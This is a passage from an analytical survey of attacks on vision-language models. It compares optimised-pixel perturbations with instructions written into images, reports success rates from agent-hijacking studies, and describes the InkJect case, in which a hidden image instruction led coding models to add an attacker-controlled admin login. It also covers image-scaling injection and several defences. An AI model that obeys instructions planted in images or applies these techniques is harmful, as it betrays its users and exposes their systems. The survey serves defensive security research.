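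A lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that pixel attacks are not used, because they are hard to recognise. The picture looks ordinary, and the wrong answer looks like a mistake that VLMs make anyway. To prove an attack, an investigator would need the original file and a reason to examine it.

If investigators had documented 100 randomly chosen attacks on AI systems and none used optimised pixels, the true share of pixel attacks could still be as high as about 3%. If investigators were also only a tenth as likely to recognise a pixel attack as any other kind, the share could be as high as 24%. Real collections are not random samples, so even these limits are uncertain.

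The lack of known cases is evidence against large, costly campaigns. If altered pictures had caused thousands of fraudulent payments, for example, someone would probably have investigated the files. It is much weaker evidence against occasional attacks, or against people altering a picture to get it past an automated check.

### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

The best-known argument that attackers seldom use such methods is "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with both industry and universities. According to a summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack.

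The argument is mainly that attackers want a result, such as a payment or a stolen password, and have no reason to use a sophisticated method if a simple one works. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that research often studies the wrong problem. Researchers usually attack a model on its own, whereas a real attacker has to get past the whole system around it. Researchers also try to keep their changes imperceptible, which a real attacker may not need to do.

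*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects intruders in network traffic. Attackers do not have this software's weights, and its owners do not let outsiders query it. The measurements it uses depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change one without affecting the rest. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

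These reasons apply less well to VLMs. Anyone can download encoders that resemble those in commercial models, and anyone with an account can query a commercial service. An attacker can also change each pixel almost independently of the others. The technical obstacles that protect network software are therefore much weaker for images, so the argument has to depend on incentives.

Even if no real attacker computes gradients, some may still use optimised inputs, because attackers can optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. An attacker could instead choose candidates at random and keep the best, which would be less efficient but still an optimised attack. The ZO-SPSA attack on VLMs works without computing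 gradients, although it needs the model's output probabilities.

Attackers also do not need to understand the mathematics, because they can run working software that someone else has published, as they do with many hacking tools. A claim about what attackers could do in 2022 may therefore not hold for long.

Attackers also have more to gain than in 2022, when deceiving an image model usually produced a wrong label. A VLM that operates a browser or edits a company's code can take harmful actions if an attacker controls it. But attackers would still choose the easiest method that works, and for many purposes that is to write an instruction in the picture.

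### Instructions written in pictures

Text-in-image attacks need no gradients and use very little computing power. Dai and colleagues note that even untrained users can carry them out. These attacks also avoid the problem of transfer, because nearly all VLMs learn to read text in pictures.

Words also give an attacker much more precise control. A false scene prepared on surrogate models usually conveys the general subject of a picture but loses many of its details. A sentence can name a particular file, web address or action, and those details are preserved if the model reads the words correctly, though it may still ignore the instruction.

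Success rates depend heavily on the goal and the model. Jain and colleagues list an average success rate of 82.5% for FigStep, which writes harmful requests in a picture. They list at most 15.8% for a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues, who used instructions in pictures to make VLMs abandon the user's task for a different one. Getting a model to read an instruction is evidently easier than getting it to prioritize that instruction over the user's.

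A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* by Clusmann and colleagues tested such attacks on VLMs in cancer medicine. Jain and colleagues classify the attack as black-box and give a success rate of 67% for GPT-4o, with different rates for other models. An attacker could use a written instruction to request a plausible mistake, such as leaving a finding out of the report, whereas M-Attack-V2 made models describe chest X-rays as everyday scenes.

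*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes an attack that the security company DeepKeep calls InkJect. The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository, and a VLM reads them while working on a programming task. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that would have given the attacker access to the website.

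DeepKeep says that the attack affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that it informed OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The example shows that the attack can work, but Davison gives no success rates and says only that they varied between models.

Attackers can also hide an instruction in a picture so that it becomes readable only after a service shrinks the picture. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Google's Gemini tools in 2025. A user who checks the original picture would not see the instruction, so a service can reduce the risk by showing the user the picture as the model receives it.

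### Defending against words

Defences that remove faint pixel changes do little against text that the model can read. Jain and colleagues describe several alternatives. An application can first check that a picture is the kind it expects, so a receipt-reading service would reject a page of instructions. Developers can also separate the user's instructions from other content and train the model to treat that content only as information. Detection software can look for suspicious instructions, but attackers can often evade it by rewording them.

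Simple changes to the prompt can also help. Dai and colleagues describe a classification test in which the answer options mentioned that a picture might contain misleading words. For example, an option could be "a dog with the word 'cat' written on it" instead of "a dog". This helped the model distinguish the object from the text.

As these defences improve, attackers may have more reason to use optimised pixels. Some evidence already suggests that written instructions are not always the better choice. The jailbreak method by Zhang and colleagues beat FigStep on GPT-5.6, although it took more work because it needed responses from the target model. Attackers can also combine the two approaches by putting readable words and optimised pixels in the same picture.

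### Attacks on software agents

Software agents give attackers the strongest incentive, because a deceived agent can send messages, change files or reveal private data. Several studies have used optimised images against them. Fu and colleagues (2023) made models misuse tools such as a calendar. Gu and colleagues (2024) studied how a single image could jailbreak a large population of agents. Aichberger and colleagues (2025) used altered patches of an image to attack agents that operate a computer, and Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that combine images and text.

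Other researchers used content that needs no optimised pixels. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) showed pop-ups to agents, and Liao and colleagues (2025) placed misleading content on web pages to obtain personal data. The table gives the success rates and level of access that Jain and colleagues list for all six studies.

| Study | Method | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Optimised image | White-box | 98% |
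| Gu and colleagues | Optimised image | White-box | Near 100% |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Optimised patches | Grey-box | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Optimised image | White-box and black-box | Above 67% |
| Zhang, Yu and Yang | Pop-ups | Black-box | 86% |
| Liao and colleagues | Planted web content | Black-box | Up to 70% |

In all four studies of optimised images, the attackers had at least some access to the system's internals. The two studies of ordinary web content reached high success rates without such access. The studies' success rates measure different things, so they do not prove that pop-ups are more effective than optimised images, but they suggest why an attacker without the model's weights might try a pop-up first.

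Jain and colleagues list the study by Wu and colleagues as grey-box elsewhere in their survey. The label is hard to choose because an agent can consist of several models. For example, it might use a public model to caption pictures and a hidden commercial model to choose actions. An attacker could compute gradients for the captioning model and use a false caption to mislead the commercial one, whose secrecy would then offer little protection.

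Success also depends on the action an attacker wants. Han and colleagues got agents to choose the attacker's content on a web page and act on it in 91.9% of attempts, while only 20.3% of attempts in *AgentHijack* ended in a malicious command.

This difference affects which attacks are worth attempting. A dishonest seller might need an agent to make only one wrong click, which an altered product photo could cause. Someone who wants the agent to install software needs it to run a specific command, and written instructions are better suited to that. Developers can limit the damage from both by restricting what an agent may do and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

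### A public warning and the evidence behind it

Public announcements can make an attack sound more general than the experiments show. In June 2026, Florida International University publicised research by Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia on a method called JaiLIP. In *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) compares an altered picture of a panda to a skeleton key for a business's AI agent. According to the article, small models of the kind businesses use for accounting or customer service are particularly vulnerable.

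The only model the article names is BLIP-2, an open VLM from 2023. In one test, an altered picture of a traffic light led BLIP-2 to explain how to drive through a red light without getting a ticket. Overall, the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The article gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 5% to nearly 10% or from 40% to nearly 80%. The article also doesn't describe a test on a working business agent.

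The article also does not specify what access the researchers had. The "LIP" in JaiLIP stands for "loss-guided image perturbation", and calculating a loss normally requires the model's weights or at least its output probabilities. Both are available for BLIP-2. The reported results therefore do not show that the method works on a commercial service that returns only text.

Later in the article, the warning is limited to vulnerabilities in open-source or lightly protected systems. It is most relevant to a business that runs a public model unchanged. An attacker who identifies the model can download the same weights and compute the gradients directly, so the model is not hidden in practice. Light retraining would not reliably protect the business either, because images optimised on several near copies of a model transferred well in tests by Schaeffer and colleagues.
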